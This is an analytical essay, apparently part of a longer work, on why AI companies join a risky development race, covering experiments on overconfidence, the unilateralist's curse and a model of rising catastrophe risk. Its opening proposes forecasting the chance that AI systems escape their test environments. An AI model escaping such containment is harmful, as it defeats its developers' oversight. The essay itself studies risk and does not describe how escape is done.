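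Staff at AI developers could estimate, for each developer, the chance that one of its AI systems will escape its test environment in the coming year, and researchers could check the estimates against confirmed incidents. Over several years, this would show whether people are systematically too optimistic about their own employer. It would hold everyone to the same definition of "safe", though it would not show which developer is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

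Answers would have to be anonymous, because many people seem to keep quiet in meetings. People who have worked at two of the developers, or who have left the industry, would make a valuable comparison group, though those who left in anger have their own biases. Some staff could also read the rivals' safety documents and then answer again. If *g* shrank, ignorance about rivals was probably part of the cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be loyalty or a flattering definition of safety, though the documents may also have been unconvincing.

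## Experiments on overconfidence and market entry

Founders who overrate their own company add to the race only if that belief leads them to enter it. The closest evidence on whether overconfidence leads to entry comes from people starting ordinary businesses and from laboratory games in which players decide whether to enter a market.

### New business owners and their odds

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting or buying a firm. Of these owners, 81 percent put their own business's odds of success at seven in ten or better, and 33 percent put them at ten in ten. Only 39 percent gave odds of seven in ten or better for "any business like yours". On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in ten and similar businesses 5.9.

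Earlier studies had found that at least half of new businesses close or change hands within five years. Some of those are profitable sales, but the owners probably still judged other people's businesses more accurately than their own.

Cooper and colleagues also checked whether better-prepared owners were more confident. They looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, business partners and starting capital. Together these explained 1 percent of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves. Badly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones. If AI founders are similar, a founder's conviction doesn't help outsiders identify the careful company.

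One weakness of the survey is that the typical owner answered it after a year in business. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that this happened here. If so, some of the optimism was a result of entering the market rather than a cause. The survey also left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. To find out whether a high opinion of oneself leads to entry, researchers needed to watch people decide whether to enter.

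### Camerer and Lovallo's market game

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied market entry with a game played in eight sessions of 12 to 16 players. At the start of each round they announced the market's capacity, which was two, four, six or eight. Every player then decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept the $10 they started with. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the capacity, shared $50, with more for the better ranks. When the capacity was two, for example, the top two entrants received $33 and $17. Every other entrant lost $10.

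Each group played 12 rounds in which chance set the ranks and 12 in which skill did, measured by puzzles or by a quiz about sports and current events. The players took the test only after making all their entry decisions. After each round, they learned how many people had entered, but not how they ranked.

The chance rounds show how often the same people would enter when skill made no difference. If they entered more often when skill determined the ranks, a taste for risk could not explain the difference.

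The entrants' combined profit was $50 minus $10 for each entrant beyond the capacity, so they broke even with five too many. It averaged $16.87 in the chance rounds, which corresponds to between three and four surplus entrants, and -$1.56 in the skill rounds, which corresponds to slightly more than five. About two more players therefore entered per round when they were betting on their own ability rather than on chance.

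Camerer and Lovallo also varied how they recruited people. For four sessions they advertised an ordinary experiment with a chance to earn money. For the other four they said in advance that pay would depend on knowledge of sports and current events, and that people who were very good might earn a lot. In the ordinary sessions, average profit fell from about $20 in the chance rounds to $11 in the skill rounds. In the sessions recruited for skill, it fell from about $14 to a loss of about $13, a drop three times as large.

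Camerer and Lovallo call their explanation reference group neglect. A sports fan who reads the second invitation thinks, perhaps correctly, that they know more about sport than most people. But their opponents will be other fans who read the same invitation and had the same thought, and against them the advantage may vanish. AI founders can make the same mistake if they compare themselves with a typical technology company and forget why their rivals were founded. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI, whose own founders had meant it to be the careful alternative to Google.

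The players might also have entered because they didn't expect so much company. To test this, Camerer and Lovallo had everyone forecast the number of entrants in each round, and most players' forecasts were about right. From each forecast they worked out what the player must have expected the average entrant to earn:

expected average profit = (50 − 10 × (forecast entrants − capacity)) ÷ forecast entrants.

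Suppose the capacity is four and a player forecasts ten entrants, who would together lose $10, or $1 each on average. A player who enters anyway seems to expect to finish in the top four. Cain and colleagues conclude that the players who entered on skill expected to make money themselves but expected the other entrants to lose money.

### Could honest mistakes explain the extra entry?

Many new companies can fail even if potential founders are not overconfident on average. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia consider potential founders whose estimates of their own skill are right on average but often too high or too low individually. Some who overestimate their skill enter the market and fail, while some who underestimate it stay out when they would have succeeded, and those missed successes go uncounted. In one simulation, potential founders underrated themselves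 by almost one standard deviation on average, yet 22 percent of those who entered the toughest market still failed.

Hogarth and Karelaia also dispute that the difference between skill rounds and chance rounds proves overconfidence. In a small market, a person who knows nothing about their own rank should usually stay out, but a person with even a rough idea that they are good at the quiz has a reason to enter. More people may therefore enter when skill counts, even if no one is overconfident.

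This is a fair objection to the comparison between the two kinds of round, but it does less to explain the losses. Hogarth and Karelaia count every failed entrant as excess entry, and some failures are normal when people take sensible risks. But people taking sensible risks should at least break even as a group. Collins notes that in the sessions recruited for skill, the entrants lost money in most rounds. They did so even though they had forecast that many others would enter.

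A liking for betting on oneself could explain even the players' losses. They forecast how many people would enter, not where they would rank, so their belief that they would win is only inferred from their decision to enter. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, tested this explanation on students in Barcelona. Sixty of them took a test of general knowledge and logic, then chose between a gamble with even odds and one whose odds depended on how they had done compared with the others. A control group chose between the same gambles but knew only that the second had unknown odds. The students were more willing to take the uncertain gamble when it depended on their own ability, and it made no difference whether they were over- or underconfident about their scores.

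That sounds a little like Musk's explanation for founding xAI, that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A founder with this preference might enter the market even after judging the safety gap, *g*, accurately. However, Grieco and Hogarth did find that students neglected their rivals. The students judged their rank by their own scores, although a high score on an easy test is weak evidence of a high rank.

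### The replications by Danková and Servátka

Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions had only male players. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the game with equal numbers of men and women, first with 118 people in New Zealand and then with 112 in the Czech Republic. The first experiment stayed close to the original but used mazes instead of puzzles. The second ranked players by how many sums they could solve, because earlier research had found that men and women do equally well at this.

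Neither experiment reproduced the main result. The table gives the entrants' average total profit per round.

| Experiment | How players were recruited | Chance rounds | Skill rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, United States | ordinary invitation | $20 | $11 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, United States | for skill | $14 | −$13 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | ordinary invitation | NZ$25 | NZ$24 |
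| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | for skill | NZ$33 | NZ$29 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | ordinary invitation | 260 crowns | 210 crowns |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | for skill | 210 crowns | 204 crowns |

Profits were lower in the skill rounds every time, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. In New Zealand an average of 6.3 people entered when skill counted and 5.8 when it didn't. In the Czech Republic the figures were 7.5 and 7.2. If the effect exists in these groups, it is much smaller than the two extra entrants in the original experiment.

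Recruiting for skill did not raise entry either. In New Zealand it lowered entry, because women recruited this way entered less often. Women who answered the invitation about sports and current events entered 27 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for women who answered the ordinary invitation. They also scored lower on the quiz than the men who took part with them, so their caution was sensible.

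In both of Danková and Servátka's experiments, the switch from chance to skill raised men's entry hardly more than women's. Their data therefore don't support the idea that overconfident entry is a male problem, or that the original experiment is a good guide to the founders of OpenAI because the four who argued over control in 2017 were all men. Danková and Servátka suggest other possible reasons why their results differed from the original ones, including the countries, the two decades between the studies and details of recruitment. Their players were also all undergraduates, while two of the original sessions used MBA students.

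Another of their findings complicates reference group neglect. The people who came because skill would count did no better on the tests than those who came for an ordinary experiment, so a player who forgot that the others had chosen to come for that reason was overlooking something that hardly mattered. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so readers can't tell whether their volunteers were more skilled. Similarly, an AI company isn't careful just because its founders believed they were, and a field full of companies founded on that belief might be no safer than any other.

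### Easy markets fill up and hard ones don't

In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and players in an entry game. All three groups decided whether to enter mainly by judging their own competence, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This produces too many entrants only if the market looks easy. Collins reports that when Moore and colleagues made the task harder, too few people entered. The players who found it hard seem to have overlooked that everyone else would too.

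Cain and colleagues found the same preference when they let people choose their market. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then had each person choose which quiz to compete on. One quiz carried a $90 prize and the other $45. About two-thirds of people, 107 in all, chose the easy quiz, whichever quiz had the larger prize. Their expected winnings averaged $2.52, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Overplacement predicted people's choices, even though they underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz.

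In a second experiment, people could also decline to compete. Cain and colleagues asked half of the participants to estimate the others' scores and choices before making their own. If participants had simply forgotten about the competition, this should have led fewer of them to choose the easy quiz, but 65 percent still chose it, compared with 64 percent of the rest. The researchers conclude that people do think about their competitors but underestimate them. So a reminder that rival developers also care about safety may not change a founder's mind. Cain and colleagues think better information about the competitors would be more effective.

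The few people who chose the hard quiz in that experiment are the most interesting group for AI. They were right to think themselves slightly better than average, since they averaged 2.3 correct answers out of ten, compared with 1.9 for everyone, but they thought they had got 5.3. A developer could similarly be right that it is safer than most and badly wrong about how safe it is. The quiz-takers' advantage also shrank once the contest started, because they were competing only with each other.

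These results could predict too many AI developers or too few, depending on which task potential founders have in mind when they rate themselves. Alignment resembles the hard quiz, so if they rate themselves on that, most would be expected to stay out and leave the field to a confident minority. They would be expected to enter more readily if they rate themselves on behaving like a careful company, which is closer to the easy quiz.

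### From the laboratory to AI developers

AI developers select themselves, as the volunteers in the market game did. No one checked the safety record of OpenAI's or Anthropic's founders before letting them start. Feedback also comes late in both cases. Camerer and Lovallo's players made 24 decisions before learning how they ranked. A developer gets some earlier feedback from tests and incidents, but it may not find out whether it can control a system more capable than its makers until it has built one. Even prompt feedback may not correct overconfidence. Cain and colleagues cite an experiment in which players got full results after each of 12 rounds and still crowded into the easy contests.

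The players in these games all decided at once, though, while AI developers entered over more than a decade and could look at those already there. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked for a rival. Such experience should make people better judges of the competition, and none of these games gave players comparable information.

The largest difference between these cases and AI development is who gains and who loses. A player who overrated their own knowledge usually ranked low and paid the $10 personally. An overconfident restaurant owner also tends to run out of money and leave the market. But if an AI developer overrates its own safety and causes a catastrophe, nearly all of the loss falls on people who never chose to enter. Until then, the mistake may cost the developer nothing and may even help it make money faster. AI developers therefore mostly lack the main thing that discourages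 overconfident entry in an ordinary market, which is having to bear the loss themselves.

A founder who sincerely wants to protect the public has a reason for restraint that the players lacked. Players in the game did worse when their rivals were more skilled, but a founder who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should welcome a more careful rival, whose presence removes the reason to enter. Such a founder should be eager to find out whether a competitor is doing the job well, and should be easier to talk out of starting a company than someone who wants to open a restaurant.

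Few founders can be that disinterested, since building AI also brings money and influence. An experiment closer to their position would pay the winner a prize and make bystanders bear the losses. It would also let some players win by being safer, and test whether they stayed out when they learned that someone else was even safer.

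## The unilateralist's curse: when the most optimistic judge decides

Even founders who were unselfish and didn't overrate themselves would start harmful companies too often if each could decide alone. One person who thinks the company is a good idea is enough to start it, and if the idea is bad, that person has probably misjudged it more than anyone else. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, adapting it from a problem economists already knew from auctions.

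### The winner's curse in auctions

Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill in one stretch of seabed. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company relies on its own experts. Even if the experts are right on average, some of their estimates are far too high, and the company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most. It wins because it overestimated, and it may well pay more than the oil is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971 after noticing how far apart bids were. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan drilling rights, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

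Economists who later studied drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico disagreed about whether the oil companies had lost money. One group found an average loss of $192,128 per lease across 1,223 leases. Another group, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies had made a profit, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

A classroom experiment gives cleaner evidence. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, asked 419 business students in Boston to bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8, which the students didn't know, and their average estimate was too low at $5.13. Yet the winning bid averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Similarly, most people able to start an AI developer might be too pessimistic about the idea, and the one who went ahead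 could still be too optimistic.

### The model of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, and the other nations' refusals make no difference.

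Bostrom and colleagues show how often this would happen by imagining *N* agents who want only the common good. The act they are considering has a true value, *V*, which is the same whoever carries it out. Nobody knows *V*, so each agent estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error wouldn't help you predict another's.

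Suppose the act is harmful, so that *V* is below zero. An agent will wrongly go ahead if the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means bigger than −*V*. Let *F*(−*V*) be the chance that an error is smaller than that, so that the agent holds back. The chance that all *N* agents hold back is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance *P* that at least one of them acts is therefore

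P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. If *V* is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. One agent alone then holds back 84 percent of the time and acts 16 percent of the time. Four agents all hold back only half the time, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. The chance that at least one agent acts is 58 percent with five agents and 82 percent with ten, even though each judges as well as the single agent.

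The agents in this model are neither selfish nor biased, since their errors are equally likely in either direction. If the five agents pooled their estimates and acted on the average, most of their errors would cancel out. But the decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed *V* by more as the group grows. When *V* is −1, the highest of five estimates is on average about 0.16 above zero. As *N* increases, a harmful act becomes practically certain, unless there is a limit to how large anyone's error can be.

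A harmful act is most likely to go ahead when the harm is small compared with the agents' uncertainty about it. If *V* is −2 instead of −1, the chance that one of five agents acts falls from 58 to 11 percent, and at −3 it is below 1 percent. A good act is unlikely to be missed, because all five agents would have to be too cautious at once. If *V* is +1, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

### Adding overplacement and shared errors

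Founders who overrate their own care will also tend to overrate the good their company would do. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that optimism bias makes a harmful act more likely, but treat it as a separate problem. The two can occur together, and a simple extension of their model shows how much worse the result is. Suppose every agent's estimate is too high by 0.5, on top of the random error. This number is illustrative, since nobody has measured the bias in AI founders. The table gives the chance that at least one agent carries out an act whose true value is −1.

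| Agents | No bias | Every estimate 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

For five agents, a bias half the size of a typical error raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58 to 84 percent, about the same as adding five or six unbiased agents.

In practice, AI developers' errors are not independent. Their staff read the same research and often used to work together, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a standard model in which each agent's error is partly its own and partly shared. If half the variation in errors is shared, the chance that at least one of five unbiased agents acts falls from 58 to 41 percent. If all of it is shared, the five always agree, and the chance is 16 percent, the same as for one agent. With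 the extra bias of 0.5, the chance is 65 percent when half the variation is shared and 31 percent when all of it is.

Shared errors therefore weaken the curse but make mistakes harder to catch. If five agents judge a bad idea independently, most will usually see that it is bad and can say so, but if they all rely on the same mistaken research, a founder who asks around will hear only agreement.

### Correcting for being the most optimistic

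A bidder who understands the winner's curse estimates what the oil is worth assuming theirs is the highest bid, and so bids less. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone who could act alone reason the same way, by estimating the value of the act on the assumption that they are the most optimistic and that everyone else would hold back.

In their worked example, the agents start by expecting *V* to follow the same bell curve as the errors, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

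An agent whose estimate is 0.54 should expect acting to be no better than holding back. It should first halve the estimate to 0.27, because the initial belief that *V* is around zero deserves as much weight as one unreliable estimate. The agent's decision matters only if the other agent holds back, which means the other's estimate must be below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero.

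This caution prevents most of the harm. If four agents use the threshold of 1 and *V* is −1, the chance that at least one of them acts falls from 50 to 9 percent. They lose little of the benefit, since if *V* is +1, at least one of them still acts 94 percent of the time. But the threshold does not correct a bias that the agents don't know they have. If all four estimates are 0.5 too high, the chance of the harmful act rises from 9 to 24 percent.

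Agents can also correct for the curse by sometimes ignoring good news. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, each agent sees a red or green light. Green means "go ahead" and is right 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five agents, and the act is equally likely to have a value of +1 or −1. If they act whenever they see green, they gain 0.12 on average. If each ignores a little over half of the green lights at random, they gain 0.21.

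Few people seem to make such corrections without help. The students bidding on jars should have bid less when they had more competitors, but Bazerman and Samuelson found no clear sign that they did, though group sizes ranged from four to 26. In other auctions that Thaler describes, bidders in groups of three to five usually made money. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost an average of 88 cents per auction, whereas rational bidders would have gained $4.68. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a similar experiment. In a related problem about buying a company, only five of 69 business students learned to avoid the trap in 20 attempts with feedback.

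The correction would be even harder for an AI founder than for the bidders, who knew how many rivals they had. A founder has to guess how many people could have started a similar company. That number should include everyone who might have acquired the money and skills but never tried because they thought it a bad idea, such as the pessimists of 2015 whom Yudkowsky and Soares mention. *N* is therefore larger than the number of developers, perhaps much larger. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the full calculation will usually be impractical, but a founder could still ask why so many capable people with similar information stayed out.

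### How well the model fits AI developers

Some decisions by AI developers, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous AI system, fit the model closely. Anyone can copy published weights, so one developer is enough to make them available to everyone, and it hardly matters which one does. The decision to start a company fits less well, because a founder who uses the entry argument believes that *V* depends on who acts, and that their own company would do good where someone else's would do harm.

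Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy AGI and considers the case where each thinks itself safer than the other. Each sees an extra benefit in going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived safety gap, *g*. Suppose *g* is ten percentage points and the loss would be ten times the cost of deploying the system. The premium then covers the whole cost of deployment, so a developer would break even with a system that earned nothing. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear AI most have the strongest reason to hurry.

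Tan calls the saviour premium the unilateralist's curse, but the two have different mechanisms. A single developer with an exaggerated *g* is enough to produce the saviour premium, while the curse requires several people who can each act alone, none of whom has to exaggerate anything.

A case from 1939 resembles the entry argument more closely than the sulfate example does. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to believe that he had misjudged both sides, overestimating the German threat and underestimating the chance that the United States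 would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether his original decision was wrong.

The model's main result still holds when *V* depends on who acts. If five people could each start a harmful AI company, with *V* equal to −0.5, −0.75, −1, −1.25 and −1.5, and their errors were the same as before, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. This is slightly higher than when all five values are −1.

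Some companies may really do good, as their founders believe, but the founder with the highest estimate is not necessarily right. If companies differ in their true value as much as people err in judging it, then on average half of the top estimate's lead over the others is real and half is error. If the true differences are only a third as large as the errors, nine-tenths of the lead is error. So a founder needs evidence that developers differ greatly in safety and that people can tell which ones are safer. Cooper and colleagues' survey casts some doubt on the second point, because well-prepared business owners were hardly more confident than badly prepared ones.

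The advice to be suspicious of one's own optimism applies only partly, because people who decided against starting an AI company were judging their own prospects. Someone who stayed out because they would have been a bad manager has given other founders no reason to doubt themselves. But several questions are the same for everyone, such as whether anyone can make superintelligence safe, whether people could prevent it from being built, and how much one more company would speed up the others. If most well-informed people are more pessimistic than a founder about these questions, the founder has good reason to reconsider.

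Bostrom and colleagues also assume that it matters only whether at least one agent acts. That is roughly true of leaking a secret, but several AI developers can enter, and each may add to the danger. With five possible founders and a true value of −1, an average of 0.8 enter if they are unbiased and 1.5 if every estimate is 0.5 too high. One entry can also lead to another, as OpenAI's did to Anthropic's, because people who distrust the new company may start their own.

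The same arithmetic shows why developers who want to stop together may fail. Suppose a pause would have a value of +1 but needs all five developers to agree, and each judges it with the same kind of unbiased error. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58 percent.

### Armstrong on institutions that already correct the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already deals with the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of these ideas probably are, but society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong also thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because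 countries now negotiate about such things.

Armstrong names three areas in which people cannot rely on this kind of protection. The first is very unlikely but extremely harmful events, which happen too seldom for institutions to learn from them. The second is any activity that governments regulate badly, as they did when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. He wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, belonged to all three.

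His argument is therefore a good reason not to worry about the curse in most of science and business, but a weak one for AI founders. Founders who accept the entry argument believe that institutions won't stop a careless developer, so they can't also expect those institutions to correct their own mistakes. If institutions became strong enough to do that, they could probably stop careless rivals too, and the founders would lose their reason to enter.

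### The argument that the curse is mostly good

Hornbein (2020) makes a broader objection in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many people we now admire acted without general approval, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. Hornbein thinks people already have too many reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a general rule against acting alone would add another. He would rather critics of a project argue about the specific harm it might do.

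Bostrom and colleagues had raised much of this objection themselves. They concede that their principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone would hold back enough to cancel the curse, might have done harm if everyone had followed it in the past. As possible explanations, they suggest that we remember successes better than failures, or that past societies were so hostile to independent thought that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. In the 2013 version they also suggest luck. If thousands of inventions all depended on whether science and innovation are good for people, their success may amount to winning one very large bet rather than thousands of separate ones.

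Hornbein is right that a general suspicion of acting alone would do harm, and his examples are hard to dismiss. But most of his heroes took great personal risks to help others, and if they had been wrong, the damage would have been limited. One of his examples even supports caution. We admire Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, because in 1983 he judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not set off a response.

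The pressures that Hornbein describes also seem weak for AI founders, whom investors have given billions of dollars. The curse can be useful when it offsets strong pressure not to act, but here money and prestige also encourage founders to act.

Readers of Hornbein's post debated whether modern technology is a special case. One argued that acting alone was good "until it suddenly isn't", because some inventions could now do irreversible harm to everyone. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. The second reader has a point about technology in general, but the founders who use the entry argument can't make it as easily, since they say AI could cause human extinction. A sensible compromise, from another comment, is to think independently but consult many views before taking an important step.

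### Disagreement about facts and values

Another objection is that developers simply think a catastrophe is less likely than their critics do, or care more about benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth. On this view, the word "curse" only makes an ordinary disagreement sound sinister.

But the curse arises from ordinary disagreement, at least when it is about facts. *V* is a fact that people estimate differently, and the person with the most hopeful estimate decides. Much of the dispute about AI is factual. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of public figures into separate claims. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, argues that people have little incentive to build a desire for domination into AI. He also predicts that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for one developer to gain a lasting advantage. LeCun may be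 right about both, but these are factual claims, and people who rely on them could be mistaken.

Researchers also disagree widely about the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. With opinions so divided, any large group of potential founders is likely to include some who are very optimistic.

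The objection is stronger when the disagreement is about values. One person might accept a 10 percent chance of disaster to cure most diseases, while another would refuse. They have no common *V* to be wrong about, so the model doesn't apply. The person most willing to gamble still decides for everyone, which may be unfair even if nobody has made a mistake. However, this poorly describes the founders who use the entry argument. They say they share the fear of catastrophe, and they disagree about who is careful, which is largely a question of fact.

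People who make this objection have also proposed a test, which is that developers forced by competition to go faster than they would like should be lobbying for limits on everyone while still racing. In 2025 the objectors saw no such lobbying. By September 2026, Axios reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

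Public appeals are easy to make, so they do not prove that developers would accept strict limits. They also point to a different problem from the curse. A person under the curse goes ahead because they wrongly believe that doing so will do good. A developer that wants everyone to slow down but keeps going may judge the danger correctly but think that stopping alone would only let a rival win.

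## How one argument brings in many developers and raises the total risk

People who distrusted Google founded OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders founded Anthropic. Each group could believe it had made the world safer, but the danger depends on what all the companies do together. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how a series of new companies can each look helpful to its founders and still leave everyone in more danger than if the first developer had remained the only one.

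### When one more developer seems to help

Suppose there is one developer, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence. Other founders can join the race. All developers are equally likely to win, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Every founder puts the chance at 10 percent if their own company wins and 20 percent if any rival does, so the perceived safety gap, *g*, is ten percentage points. In fact, the chance is 20 percent whichever company wins.

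Each developer after the first also makes the others hurry. This race pressure, *c*, adds one point to the risk, whoever wins. The founders know about it and allow for it correctly.

Now take a founder who would be the *n*th developer. If this founder stays out, one of the *n* − 1 others wins, so

risk if staying out = 20 + *c* × (*n* − 2).

If the founder joins, there is a one in *n* chance that their own company wins, and in that case they expect the risk to be *g* lower. That takes *g* ÷ *n* off the total, while the extra hurry adds another *c*:

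risk if joining = 20 + *c* × (*n* − 1) − *g* ÷ *n*.

Joining therefore seems to lower the risk if

*g* ÷ *n* > *c*.

This is the earlier condition, *q* × *g* > *c*, with each company's chance of winning, *q*, equal to one in *n*.

The second founder expects to lower the risk from 20 percent to 16, which is the average of 10 and 20 plus one point for the hurry. Instead, the risk rises to 21. The third founder expects to lower it from 21 percent to 18.7, but it rises to 22.

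| Developers after the founder joins | Risk the founder sees before joining | Risk the founder expects after joining | True risk after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 18.7% | 22% |
| 4 | 22% | 20.5% | 23% |
| 6 | 24% | 23.3% | 25% |
| 9 | 27% | 26.9% | 28% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% | 29% |

Each new founder expects to lower the risk by less than the one before, because a company with more rivals is less likely to win. The ninth founder still joins, expecting to lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point overall. The tenth would expect to lower the risk by one point and raise it by one, so has no reason to enter. Entry stops at nine developers, with a true risk of 28 percent.

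### Worse even by the founders' own estimates

This outcome is bad even if we accept a founder's opinion of their own company. With nine developers, each founder puts the risk at 26.9 percent, well above the 20 percent that the second founder set out to lower. Their estimates pass 20 percent when the fourth developer enters, rising from 18.7 to 20.5 percent, and every later entry raises them further.

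However, none of them has a reason to leave. A founder who closed one of the nine companies would expect the risk to rise from 26.9 to 27 percent. They could all agree that the race has become more dangerous than the situation they wanted to improve, and each could still think that their own company makes the race slightly safer.

One of the nine companies might be right that it is safer than the rest. If it is safer by ten points, the true risk is 26.9 percent, and given what everyone else did, its founders lowered the risk a little. But if the seven other newcomers had stayed out, the risk would have been 16 percent. Most of the good the careful company could have done is lost because seven others made the same argument without being safer.

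A far-sighted founder might try to allow for later entrants, but whether this leads to more restraint depends on why those entrants join. If many people are waiting to start companies, the field will grow to nine companies whether or not the founder joins. A founder who stays out is replaced by someone else and, by their own estimate, faces a risk of 28 percent instead of 26.9 percent. In this case, foresight strengthens the case for joining, because the founder's entry no longer makes development more hurried.

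Joining can instead raise the total risk if it provokes others who would otherwise have stayed out. If the second founder expects to provoke one more company, joining still looks worthwhile, with a risk of 18.7 percent against 20 percent for staying out, but it doesn't if they expect to provoke two. OpenAI's history makes this a serious possibility, though nobody can know how many of the companies its founders and staff later started would exist without it.

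### How much hurry each company adds

The outcome changes strangely with *c*. The table assumes that *g* is still ten points and there is no shortage of founders.

| Race pressure from each new developer | Developers when entry stops | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | no limit | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 24% |
| 6 | 1 | 20% |

If new companies don't make development more rushed, the founders' overconfidence is harmless, because the companies are equally dangerous and it doesn't matter which one wins. If each new company adds six points of risk, the second founder stays out, because they expect to remove only five by entering. Between these extremes, the total risk can be higher when each company adds less, because more companies enter.

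The total risk that newcomers add is always less than the safety advantage each founder wrongly claims. The last founder to join must think that *g* ÷ *n* is greater than *c*, which means that *n* × *c* is less than *g*. The newcomers add *c* × (*n* − 1), which is smaller still. If the founders all thought themselves five points safer instead of ten, and each added one point of risk through hurry, entry would stop at four developers and the risk at 23 percent.

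The rows with the most developers are unrealistic because very few people can raise the money to build frontier AI. With ten developers and a *c* of 0.1, the risk would be only 20.9 percent. Someone who thinks newcomers hardly affect the pace can therefore reasonably consider the founders' overconfidence a minor problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives reason to think the effect could be large. Gan models companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each profits from arriving early, but a catastrophe would harm all of them. Several of the starting figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three companies race at full speed. On these assumptions, two companies would each spend 11 percent of their computing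 power on capability research and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Three would spend 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk. Four would spend 95 percent, the most the model permits, and face an 81 percent risk. Adding a fifth company changes nothing, because the others can't go any faster.

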